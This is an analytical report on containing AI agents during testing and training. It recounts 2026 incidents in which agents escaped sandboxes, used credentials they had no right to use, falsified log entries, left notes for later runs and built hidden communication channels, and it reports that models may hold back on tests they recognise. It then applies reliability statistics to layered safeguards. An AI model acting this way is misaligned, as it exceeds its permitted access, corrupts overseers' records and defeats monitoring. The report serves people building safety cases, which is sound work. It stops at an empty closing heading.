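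### "We searched the logs and found nothing"

The July review missed a January 2026 incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system during another of Irregular's tests. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find runs for the review, and the search left out a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, which is now investigating all four incidents.

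The review covered runs in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet. But wrong beliefs about which environments had internet access had caused the incidents, so a search that relied on similar beliefs was likely to overlook the same kinds of environments. Until September, anyone who read that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents could easily have assumed there were only three.

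Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. It is much better evidence than the July review because it no longer depends on choosing the right environments. However, finding the four known incidents is limited evidence of the search's sensitivity. Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search, and a method that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about one time in sixteen.

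An AI reviewer can also make the same mistake as the agent it is reviewing. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. The July review did find this incident, but the result shows that a search can include the right transcript and still miss the break-in.

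The logs themselves may be wrong. METR found that about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 OpenAI transcripts it examined contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The falsifications it noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. These statements could both be true if OpenAI's logs accurately recorded false output from the agent's machine.

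The claim "We searched the logs and found nothing" depends on several other claims. The developer has to show that it logged every run and that the search covered them all, for example by comparing the number of transcripts with a separate record of how often the model was used. It also has to show that agents could not alter the logs. To test whether the search would recognise a break-in, someone could plant realistic examples in the logs without telling the search team, and count how many the team finds.

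### Gemini stopped after it had got in

Google's Gemini reached three real organisations in May 2026, during tests that Irregular also ran. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) gives the fullest comparison with the other incidents, but it relies on reports by Reuters and The Guardian because Raftari found no public technical report from Google. According to those reports, the test environment was meant to be closed but had an unintended connection to the internet. In one case Gemini guessed a password, and in the other two it used credentials it found in public repositories. Google said the model had believed the websites were within the scope of its test and had stopped in all three cases, and that the organisations had been notified.

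Very little else is public. Raftari could not establish which version of Gemini was involved, who the organisations were, how long the access lasted or what data the model saw. Google reportedly made no announcement at first because it judged that the companies had suffered no damage. Raftari warns that the record does not establish that the cause was the same as in Anthropic's tests, even though the same firm ran both and a fictional target shared a real company's name in each.

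According to Google, Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7. But it stopped only after it had used a password or credential it had no right to use. If the safety case defines harm as unauthorised access to an outside system, containment had already failed three times.

Gemini stopped all three times, but that does not show it would stop again. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, and in July the company found this somewhat encouraging. When its researchers later restarted the run from different points, the model continued the attack on most attempts, and Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been luck. Google has not published a comparable test of Gemini.

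### Poor sandboxes or a poor method

Some security specialists think the incidents mostly show how badly people build sandboxes. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, argues that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. The chief executive of the software vendor Coder goes further in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, saying that the OpenAI incident would have unfolded very differently with a properly configured sandbox. He scored OpenAI's environment on a published scale from 0, where nothing enforces a restriction, to 4, where the thing to be protected isn't in the sandbox at all. Based on OpenAI's disclosures, he gave the network boundary a 2 and credential handling a 0 or 1. OpenAI had published too little for him to score other parts of the design.

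Good evidence supports both men, though they work for companies with something to sell. Anthropic's tests had an open connection that a simple check would have found. OpenAI gave many workloads the same credential, left a shared service where they could write messages, and kept going after its own staff had seen the agents misuse that service. After the breach, OpenAI made virtual machines compulsory for all workloads in that environment and removed the package service from it, both of which it could have done earlier.

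The opposing view is that the method itself is at fault, because a developer designs a boundary, concludes that it is sound, and then relies on it while the agent works. Raftari argues that the boundary has to be verified while the agent is operating, and that a separate layer should refuse any action outside the agreed scope even if the isolation has failed. OpenAI has moved in the same direction and now holds that checking a guarantee once is not enough, because engineers keep changing the systems it depends on.

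The rebuilt package service is the strongest evidence for this view. OpenAI's engineers had just examined it and knew that agents were attacking it, yet it failed within two days through a flaw they did not know about. On 13 July, agents used another unknown flaw to run their own code on the rebuilt service. Configuration mistakes also persist. After the July incidents, Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Raftari's remedy remains untested, and he sets out seven hypotheses that experiments could refute.

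The Anthropic incidents, and probably the Google one, are failures of construction. Better construction would also have prevented much of what happened at OpenAI, and removing the package service before July would have closed the route that the agents used. But OpenAI called its environment highly isolated even after the breach, so a developer's confidence that it has built a good sandbox is poor evidence that it has. A safety case needs results from tests of the actual boundary, repeated for as long as the agent runs, and it should also cover what happens if the boundary fails.

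The table gives the evidence that would probably have exposed each false premise before the harm was done.

| Incident | False premise | Evidence that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | The package service lets packages in but does not let agents out | Supervised attempts by the model to reach the internet through the service |
| OpenAI, May to July | Separate runs cannot share information | A test in which one run leaves a mark on the service and another looks for it |
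| OpenAI, May to July | Agents can finish their tasks inside the sandbox | A check that every task has a solution |
| OpenAI, 27 June | A serious warning will stop the evaluation | A drill in which staff on call receive a realistic alert and have to decide |
| OpenAI, 7 July | The repaired service is closed | A new red-team attack on the rebuilt service before the restart |
| Anthropic, January to July | The test environment has no internet access | An attempt to open an outside connection before every run |
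| Anthropic, July review | The search covers every run that could have reached the internet | A comparison of the transcripts searched with a separate record of all runs |
| Google, May (thin public record) | The environment is closed, and the model will recognise a real target before entering it | The same connection test, and a trial with a realistic decoy outside the permitted scope |

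## How low a failure rate can be claimed for one layer

Tests would have exposed most of the false premises behind the 2026 incidents, but the developer of the offline cluster needs more from its tests. Its target is at most one harmful escape per million demands, so it must state a failure rate for each layer and show that its evidence supports that rate.

### How engineers put a number on a safeguard

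A chemical plant may have a valve that shuts off the supply when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The valve can sit unused for years, so it can stick without anyone noticing. Suppose valves of this type stick about once in 100 years, and the operator tests each one every year and frees it if necessary. A valve that sticks will stay stuck for half a year, on average, before the next test. Each valve is therefore out of action for about half a year in every 100, so its probability of failure on demand is about 0.5 per cent. Monthly tests would cut that to about 0.04 per cent.

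IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, groups such figures into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Level 4 is the strictest.

| Level | Failures on demand, if the safeguard has to work at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if it has to work more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
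| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The valve's figure falls in the range for SIL 2 with yearly tests and SIL 3 with monthly ones.

A developer that borrows these levels for AI agents has to use the column that matches how often the layer faces a demand. At a thousand demands a day, a target of one escape per million demands allows one escape every 24,000 hours. That rate is too high even for SIL 1, although the same target would be stricter than SIL 4 if judged by the per-demand column.

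The valve calculation works because metal wears and corrodes at a rate that engineers can observe across thousands of valves. Software doesn't wear out. If a network perimeter has a mistake in its rules, it will let the same forbidden request through every time and stop all the others. Its failure rate is the share of forbidden requests that hit the mistake, so the rate depends on what the agents send as well as on the perimeter.

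### What a run of clean tests supports

Suppose a layer fails on a share *p* of demands. It passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean run is very unlikely. By convention, the upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

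Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

About 300 demands without a failure therefore support a claim that the layer fails at most once in a hundred demands. A claim of one in ten thousand, the least that SIL 4 requires, takes about 30,000 demands, and one in a million takes three million. A single layer may not need such a low failure rate if other layers catch what it misses, but the developer would first have to show that the layers' failure rates can be multiplied.

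Such a bound has 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a layer worse than the bound would have failed at least one of the tests at least 95 per cent of the time. The probability that this particular layer is good enough also depends on how good such layers usually are, so it may not be 95 per cent. If the developer initially treats every value of *p* as equally likely and then sees *n* demands without a failure, the chance of getting through the next *n* without one is only about one in two.

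One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so three million tests with one failure support a rate of 1.6 in a million. If the developer repairs the layer, the test count strictly restarts from zero, because the earlier tests were of a different layer.

Aircraft designers face much harder targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) covers failure probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a claim of one in a billion takes three billion missions without a failure. At one hour each, that is about 340,000 years of testing on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines.

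Butler and Finelli also found that reliability growth models could not remove the need for excessive testing. To use such a model, engineers record how the gaps between failures lengthen as they fix faults, fit a curve to the record and extend it into the future. They can check the curve only where they have seen failures, and at one failure in a billion missions they would wait a very long time to see any.

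Littlewood and Strigini also argued, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), that the requirements for the most critical software are often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems had prompted the paper. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood judged that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, another part of the standard recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

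A failure rate of one in a million is far less demanding than one in a billion, and some software tests are very cheap. A program that sends the perimeter a thousand forbidden requests a second will finish three million in 50 minutes. But a red-team agent may study the perimeter for hours before it attacks. If each attempt cost $100 in computing, three million would cost $300 million. The developer can easily afford the automated requests, but they may not resemble what its agents will do.

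### An agent chooses its demands

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the tests are a random sample of the demands that the layer will face in use. A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, so if passers-by each try one at random, it fails on average once in 10,000 attempts. But a thief who starts at 0000 and tries one combination a second will open it within three hours, and can then open it every time.

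The perimeter could have the same problem. Suppose it mishandles one unusual kind of request, which makes up one in ten million test requests on average. Three million random tests would miss the flaw 74 per cent of the time. The developer would then correctly conclude that the average failure rate is below one in a million, but an agent that searched for and found the flaw could get through every time it tried.

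OpenAI's agents have searched in this way. In July they devoted "a substantial amount of inference compute" to reaching the open internet, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* (2026). On 20 September an agent had to identify the author of a blog post, and its search tool returned nothing useful. The agent tried to reach search engines directly and failed, then found a misconfigured internal service through which it could question a public chatbot, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. The first few attempts alone would have looked like evidence that the boundary was sound.

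Some demands do arrive more or less at random. For example, an agent may install a program that automatically checks for updates online, and the perimeter blocks the request although nobody was looking for a weakness. The developer can sample such requests from its logs, replay them and apply the 3/*n* rule. The resulting failure rate would cover only accidental demands, and the developer should state this limit in the safety case.

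For deliberate escape attempts, the developer could count whole runs rather than single requests. It would build a copy of the cluster, give agents their ordinary training tasks there, and record how many runs end in an escape. Each run includes whatever the agent chooses to try, so the test doesn't depend on the agent's requests being random. If 30,000 runs produce no escapes, the developer can claim that at most one run in 10,000 would end in an escape, for that model, those tasks and that version of the cluster. This is a much better test, but the claim is much weaker than one in a million. A project that runs 10,000 agents at once could still expect up to one escape per launch.

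The runs also have to be independent of one another, and OpenAI's runs in July were not. But if the copy of the cluster blocks a channel that agents could communicate through in the real cluster, the test will miss anything they could do only by working together.

### Claiming resistance to a stated effort

Safe makers also face attackers who choose where to attack, and safes are rated by how long they withstand an attack, not by a failure rate. In the North American system, a TL-30 rating means that the safe withstood 30 minutes of work by skilled testers who had hand and power tools and knew how it was built. Only the time spent working on the safe counts. European ratings also take account of the tools, so a minute with a powerful drill counts for more than a minute with a hammer. A rated safe might still be opened, so the owner uses the rating to work out how quickly an alarm has to bring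 someone to the door.

The equivalent claim for the perimeter might be that a team of agents with full documentation and $1 million of computing does not get through. Computing is a better measure of effort than hours, since the developer can run a thousand agents at once. The claim also sets a deadline for the monitor, which has to detect the attack before the agents have used that much computing.

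OpenAI has published figures that suggest how much it costs to find a way through one kind of barrier. In mid-October its Cyber team used an upcoming model to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that decides what each program may do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the agents listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated virtual machines. They eventually turned 948 distinct flaws into attacks that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each of those 948 flaws.

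If a sandbox relied on that kernel alone to limit an agent's privileges, no developer could reasonably claim that the sandbox resists $1 million of effort. But OpenAI attacked a standard desktop system, and a well-built sandbox exposes much less of the kernel, so finding a way out should cost more. The average cost also differs from the cost of the first flaw, because the agents spread the cost of surveying the code over 948 results, while an attacker that needs only one can stop once it finds it.

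An effort claim is harder to maintain for agents than for safes. Agents can leave notes for later agents, as OpenAI's did, so the developer has to add up the effort of every agent over the whole run. Burglars don't usually leave notes when they give up, and their tools improve slowly.

A red-team campaign that finds nothing is also only one trial, however much it costs. With *n* = 1, the equation above gives an upper bound of 95 per cent, so the result doesn't rule out that 19 in 20 such campaigns would find a failure. Twenty clean campaigns would lower the bound to 14 per cent, which is still far above one in a million.

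The developer in the example could therefore replace "the perimeter works against this model" with two claims:

- Accidental demands get through at most once in a million, with 95 per cent confidence.
- Twenty campaigns, each with full documentation, $1 million of computing and a model at least as capable as the one in training, found no way through.

Supporting the second claim would cost $20 million and would not give the developer a failure rate to use in a calculation, but the claim would describe the attack that the perimeter is meant to stop.

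### OpenAI's red-teaming in October

OpenAI published the results of a large campaign of this kind on 23 October. Teams of agents attacked isolated, purpose-built copies of its research infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that the campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens and some of OpenAI's most capable models, including the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber. OpenAI gave the agents source code, configuration details and documents describing possible weaknesses. In some tests, OpenAI assumed that the inner layers had failed. The agent began outside its sandbox with full control of the host machine, as if it had already got past the monitors, and OpenAI tested whether the remaining barriers kept it off the internet.

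The agents got past every kind of boundary OpenAI had set them to attack. According to Diario TI, they escaped from virtual machines by combining flaws, moved between systems, and reached the internet through internal services that still had limited outside connections. They also exchanged test secrets between virtual machines that ran on the same physical hardware but had no network link. They found three other hidden channels through resources the sandboxes shared. Most of the channels were slow and hard for models to use.

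OpenAI's own summary, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), is more reassuring about the internet. The company says that none of the routes the agents found was easy to exploit without the monitors noticing. Both accounts can be true, since some routes may have been difficult to exploit and others easy for a monitor to catch. A safety case has to treat these two kinds differently. The difficult routes will probably become easier as models improve, and the visible ones are acceptable only if the monitor and the shutdown work in time.

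The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also contributed repairs to the open-source software it uses. One flaw was in Brotli, a common data-compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until October. Other flaws took longer, and OpenAI was still disclosing weaknesses in several virtual-machine projects when it published its results. OpenAI responded to the hidden channels by adding monitoring checks for models trying to coordinate, so the isolation between agents now depends partly on the monitor.

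Almost all of this is the company's own account. Diario TI notes that public records of the flaws and repairs support part of it but can't show how effective the whole design is. METR and Redwood Research found several other weaknesses in a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

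The agents also had a lot of help. 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a Chinese report, notes that most hidden-channel tests either directed the agents to a channel or gave them a protocol for using it. In another test, they had only a broad list of weaknesses and worked out the rest themselves. The results therefore don't show that agents would start passing secrets to each other unprompted. The help is an advantage for a safety case, because if agents with the source code and hints cannot get through a boundary, similar agents without them probably can't either. But OpenAI cannot use the flaws the agents found to estimate how often an unaided agent would escape.

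Token counts allow a rough comparison between the red-team campaign and a training run. Suppose the campaign used 300 billion tokens, and 10,000 agents in training each produce a million tokens a day. If the agents used all of their output to look for a way out, they would match the red team's effort in 30 days. At 1 per cent, they would take about eight years. The developer can use its logs to estimate which share is closer to the truth and decide how large the red-team campaign has to be.

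### A clean result after repairs

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after pausing it. It has since made this kind of red-teaming part of the safety cases that determine whether training can go ahead. Diario TI, citing the website Interesting Engineering, reports that the agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. Suppose a developer fixed everything its red team had found, then repeated the whole campaign and found nothing.

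This would show that the repaired boundary had withstood that red team at that level of effort.

The developer would also want to know that each repair had worked. It could repeat the original attack, provided someone had checked which flaw that attack exploits. In an early run of OpenAI's Linux project, the agents claimed 200 successes, and Help Net Security reports that 20 of them had used an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. One of those attacks might still succeed after a sound repair of the assigned flaw. It would fail if the developer had happened to close the other flaw instead, even though the assigned flaw might still be open.

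A clean result could mean that the boundary has no flaws left, or that the remaining flaws were too hard for the agents to find. The developer can get some idea of which is true by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The first team has found 12 of the second team's 15, or 80 per cent. If it has also found 80 per cent of all the flaws, there are 25 in total, and the teams have found 23 of them and missed two. But both teams are likely to miss the hardest flaws, and teams of agents that use the same model will tend to miss the same ones, so the estimate will be too low.

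The result becomes less useful as models get stronger. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that nobody knows about today, and it reports in *A thousand fewer paths to root* that stronger models found more weaknesses in Linux. An effort claim should therefore have an expiry date. If the cost of finding a flaw halved every four months, then after a year a claim that a layer resists $1 million of effort would hold for only $125,000.

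During training, the strongest model available may be the one inside the cluster. In that case, the developer has to use a recent checkpoint of that model as the attacker. If the checkpoint holds back in every test to preserve a way to escape, three million tests that find no flaws provide no more evidence of containment than one. Any flaws it does report are still real, so this problem affects only what the developer can conclude when it reports none.

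Test recognition may already have affected one set of results. In July, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an unrelated software project. According to 机器之心, Anthropic replayed the incident with newer models and found that they attacked less often, but the institute warned that these models may have known they were being tested. The result concerns the models' willingness to attack rather than their skill.

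The developer can use several kinds of attacker, including people and models from other companies. If a weaker model finds flaws that the stronger one missed, the stronger one may have been holding back. The developer can also plant flaws in the copy of the cluster and count how many the model reports. A low count would show that the model is either not skilled enough or not trying, and either way its failure to find other flaws is weak evidence that there are none. A high count is better evidence but not conclusive, because a model that could tell the planted flaws from the real ones might report only the planted ones.

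## When the failure rates of several layers may be multiplied

Suppose the developer of the offline cluster can show that its virtual machines, its perimeter and its monitor each fail on one demand in a hundred. Multiplying the three rates gives one in a million, which is the target. By the 3/*n* rule, each rate takes about 300 clean tests to support, so this approach would need 900 tests instead of the three million needed to test the whole system.

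For any three layers A, B and C, the correct formula is

P(all fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B have failed)

The developer has measured how often the monitor fails on demands in general, but the formula requires the rate at which it fails on demands that have already got past the virtual machine and the perimeter. The two rates are the same only if the layers fail independently.

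### Failures with a common cause

The simplest way to allow for dependence is the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s. It assumes that a share β of each layer's failures comes from causes that disable every layer together, and that the rest are independent. If each layer fails on a share *p* of demands, then

P(all three fail) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)³

With *p* at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.0000007. The three layers fail together about once in a thousand demands, which is a thousand times the target rate. A fourth layer would make almost no difference, because the common cause would disable it too.

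If each layer fails exactly once in a hundred demands, independent failures alone use up the whole target, leaving no room for common causes. If the developer improves every layer to one failure in 200 demands, about one in 5,700 of a layer's failures can have a cause shared with the other layers. To support that claim by the 3/*n* rule, the developer would have to observe about 17,000 failures of a layer and find that none was shared. That would take about 3.4 million demands, so the developer might as well test the whole system.

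In older industries, engineers estimate β from failure records and from checklists about how well a plant separates its safeguards. The checklist in IEC 61508 gives values between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and valves. AI containment has no comparable records, so the 10 per cent used here is only an illustration.

### Demands that are hard for every layer

Layers can also fail together when they share no parts and nothing has broken. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why for systems in which several teams each write a program to the same specification and the programs vote on the answer.

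Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a program fails on demand *x*, if we pick the program at random from all those that a team might have written. This is the difficulty of the demand. Two teams that never communicate will both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all demands, this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance, which measures how much the difficulty varies between demands. The squared average is the result the developer gets by multiplying. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every demand is equally hard. Keeping the teams apart therefore does not make their programs fail independently.

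Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins that each come up tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails on 26 per cent of tosses instead of the 25 per cent that multiplying their rates would give.

The gap is much larger when a few demands are very hard. Suppose that 99 per cent of demands defeat each layer once in a thousand times, and the remaining 1 per cent defeat it nine times in ten. Each layer then fails on about 1 per cent of demands:

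0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.01

Two layers fail together on about 0.8 per cent:

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.9² ≈ 0.0081

Multiplying the two averages would have given 0.01 per cent. The actual rate is higher because, once one layer has failed, there is a 90 per cent chance that the demand is a hard one, in which case the second layer will probably fail too. Three layers fail together on about 0.7 per cent of demands. The developer would need 88 layers to bring the rate down to one in a million.

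The model gives an average over all the programs that teams might have written, so a particular pair can do better. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two programs that fail on different demands never fail together, but the developer would have to show that it has such a pair. Someone has to measure the pair's failure rate, because Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that nobody can argue from two programs that each fail once in a thousand demands to a pair that fails once in a million.

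### Building layers that fail on different demands

Virtual machines, perimeters and monitors do different jobs, so a demand that is hard for one may be easy for another. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to cover this in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They gave each method of development its own difficulty function, which leads to

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

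The last term is the covariance. It is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both layers and negative if the demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, both layers fail on the same demand less often than independent layers with the same failure rates would.

If each layer in the example has its own 1 per cent of hard demands, and no demand is hard for more than one layer, two layers fail together only about once in 53,000 demands. The table compares this with the other cases. In every row, a single layer fails about once in a hundred demands.

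| Assumption | Two layers fail together | Three layers fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| A tenth of failures have a common cause | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same demands are hard for every layer | 1 in 123 | 1 in 137 |
| Different demands are hard for each layer | 1 in 53,000 | 1 in 36 million |

Tests of single layers cannot tell the developer which row it is in.

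*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* says that the covariance is probably not negative in practice, but that Eckhardt and Lee's result is then the worst case. Deliberate diversity is therefore worth having even when nobody knows how much it helps.

In the cluster, whether the failure rates of two layers may be multiplied probably depends on which two they are. An agent that breaks out of its virtual machine may have to do things that look nothing like its task, which a monitor has a good chance of detecting. But if the agent hides data in ordinary package requests, the perimeter lets the data through because the requests are permitted, and the monitor may not flag them for the same reason. The developer therefore has a better argument for multiplying the failure rates of the virtual machine and the monitor than those of the perimeter and the monitor.

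Diversity also has drawbacks. Airbus used different software versions in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340, though Littlewood and colleagues note that certification did not rely on this. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. It used different processors instead. A developer that forbids its sandbox team to talk to its network team takes the same risk, since both teams may miss a route that runs between their systems.

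### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

By the mid-1980s, engineers were relying on separately written programs for the same task. The Airbus A310 had two to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways had two to control its signals around Gothenburg. The signals turned red if the programs disagreed. The usual analysis assumed that such programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

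Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson used a different set for each so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already been tested on several million.

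Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates imply only about 126 such cases if failures were independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

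Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so habits learned from the same teachers cannot fully explain them.

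Using several programs still reduced failures. According to Knight and Leveson's later figures, a single program failed on average in 700 of every million cases, and three programs voting together failed in 40. If the programs had failed independently, the three together would have failed in about one case in a million. Littlewood and colleagues warn that these averages hide a lot of variation, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

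The result annoyed supporters of the method. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had done much to develop it, and three of his former students argued that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process. They said the problem was too small, the acceptance tests too few and the rules for keeping programmers apart too loose. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

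In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but never tested whether the programs failed together. Programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated. Knight and Leveson also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification dictated so much of the design that the six programs had little room to differ. A NASA study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, did test for independence. Knight and Leveson report that it also rejected independence, although its programmers used a method closely related to UCLA's. According to them, one of their critics took part in the study.

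Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on independence. Nobody in the dispute produced data showing that a stricter process eliminates shared mistakes, though their critics may be right that it reduces them. Eckhardt and Lee's model also gives a reason to expect some shared mistakes even from perfectly separated teams. Knight and Leveson's experiment used small programs and one problem, so it does not give a figure for other systems, and they said that the result might not extend further.

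Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot test the assumption of independent failures at very low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to treat it as an axiom.

### What may count as an independent layer

Chemical plants face the same problem, and their engineers deal with it mainly by refusing to count doubtful safeguards. In layer of protection analysis, an analyst takes one accident at a time and multiplies the failure rates of the safeguards against it. To qualify as an independent protection layer, a safeguard must:

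- be able to prevent the accident on its own
- be independent of whatever starts the accident
- be independent of every other layer the analyst has counted
- be open to audit, so that someone can check that it works

Suppose a tank overflows because its level sensor has stuck. An alarm that reads the same sensor will stay silent, so the analyst does not count it as a layer of protection against that accident. The plant keeps the alarm, which may still help when something else causes an overflow.

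Under the first condition, the cluster's monitor counts only as part of a single layer with the shutdown and the staff who order it, because a monitor alone prevents nothing. That layer's failure rate has to include the staff's late or mistaken decisions.

The second condition is harder to meet. A deliberate escape starts with the agent's decision to try, so the developer cannot also count the agent's good behaviour as a layer. A monitor that relies heavily on the agent's written reasoning is also doubtful as a layer, because it depends partly on the agent that is trying to escape.

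To check the third condition, the developer can list everything each layer needs to work and look for entries that appear under more than one layer. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) recommend mapping the dependencies between the layers of AI systems in this way. They argue that nobody can ensure reliability one layer at a time when weaknesses are correlated, but they offer no data on how strong the correlations are.

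The cloud provider is likely to appear in every list. If one company's software creates the virtual machines, enforces the network rules and stores the monitor's logs, a flaw in that software could affect all three. Storing the logs with a second provider would remove one overlap. Moving the perimeter to separate equipment would remove another, at considerable expense.

The identity system, which checks who is signing in and what they may do, is more dangerous because a single administrator's account could give access to every layer. If an agent took over such an account on one demand in 100,000, the cluster's failure rate would be at least ten times its target, however good its layers were. The developer can give each layer separate accounts so that no single sign-in gives access to all of them.

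Separate accounts do not help much if they belong to the same person. An administrator who misunderstands how a service works will probably make the same mistake when configuring the virtual machines and the perimeter. One convincing message from an agent could also persuade the administrator to relax both. Different people should therefore control the layers, and nobody should check their own work.

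A monitor built on a model from the same family as the agent may accept the same claims as the agent. For example, the Anthropic monitor accepted Mythos 5's belief that everything was simulated. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) lists shared base models among the known risks of large agent systems because they can make supposedly independent agents fail together. A monitor might also deliberately cover for an agent like itself.

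The developer can measure part of the dependence between monitors. Suppose it plants 100 realistic escape attempts in its logs, and two monitors miss ten each. If they fail independently, about one attempt should get past both. If eight get past both, the second monitor adds very little, and the developer should look for one that works differently. A fixed rule that flags any new outside connection could be more useful than a second model, even if it misses more attempts on its own.

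Code written by similar models is a newer common cause. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that the cost of writing many versions of a program was always the main obstacle to the method, and that language models have made it cheap. A developer could now generate 27 versions of a perimeter in a day. But Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes even though many of them worked thousands of miles apart. Versions written by one model have much more in common, so it would be rash to expect them to fail more independently.

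OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company expects models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. Its reason is that the safeguards can then improve as fast as the models do. This is a good reason, but the same model might then write the sandbox, configure the perimeter, review the monitor's alerts and carry out the red-teaming. A mistake the model tends to make could get into every layer and escape the tests. An agent based on the same model might overlook the mistake too, which would give some protection until a better model arrived.

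### One agent against every layer

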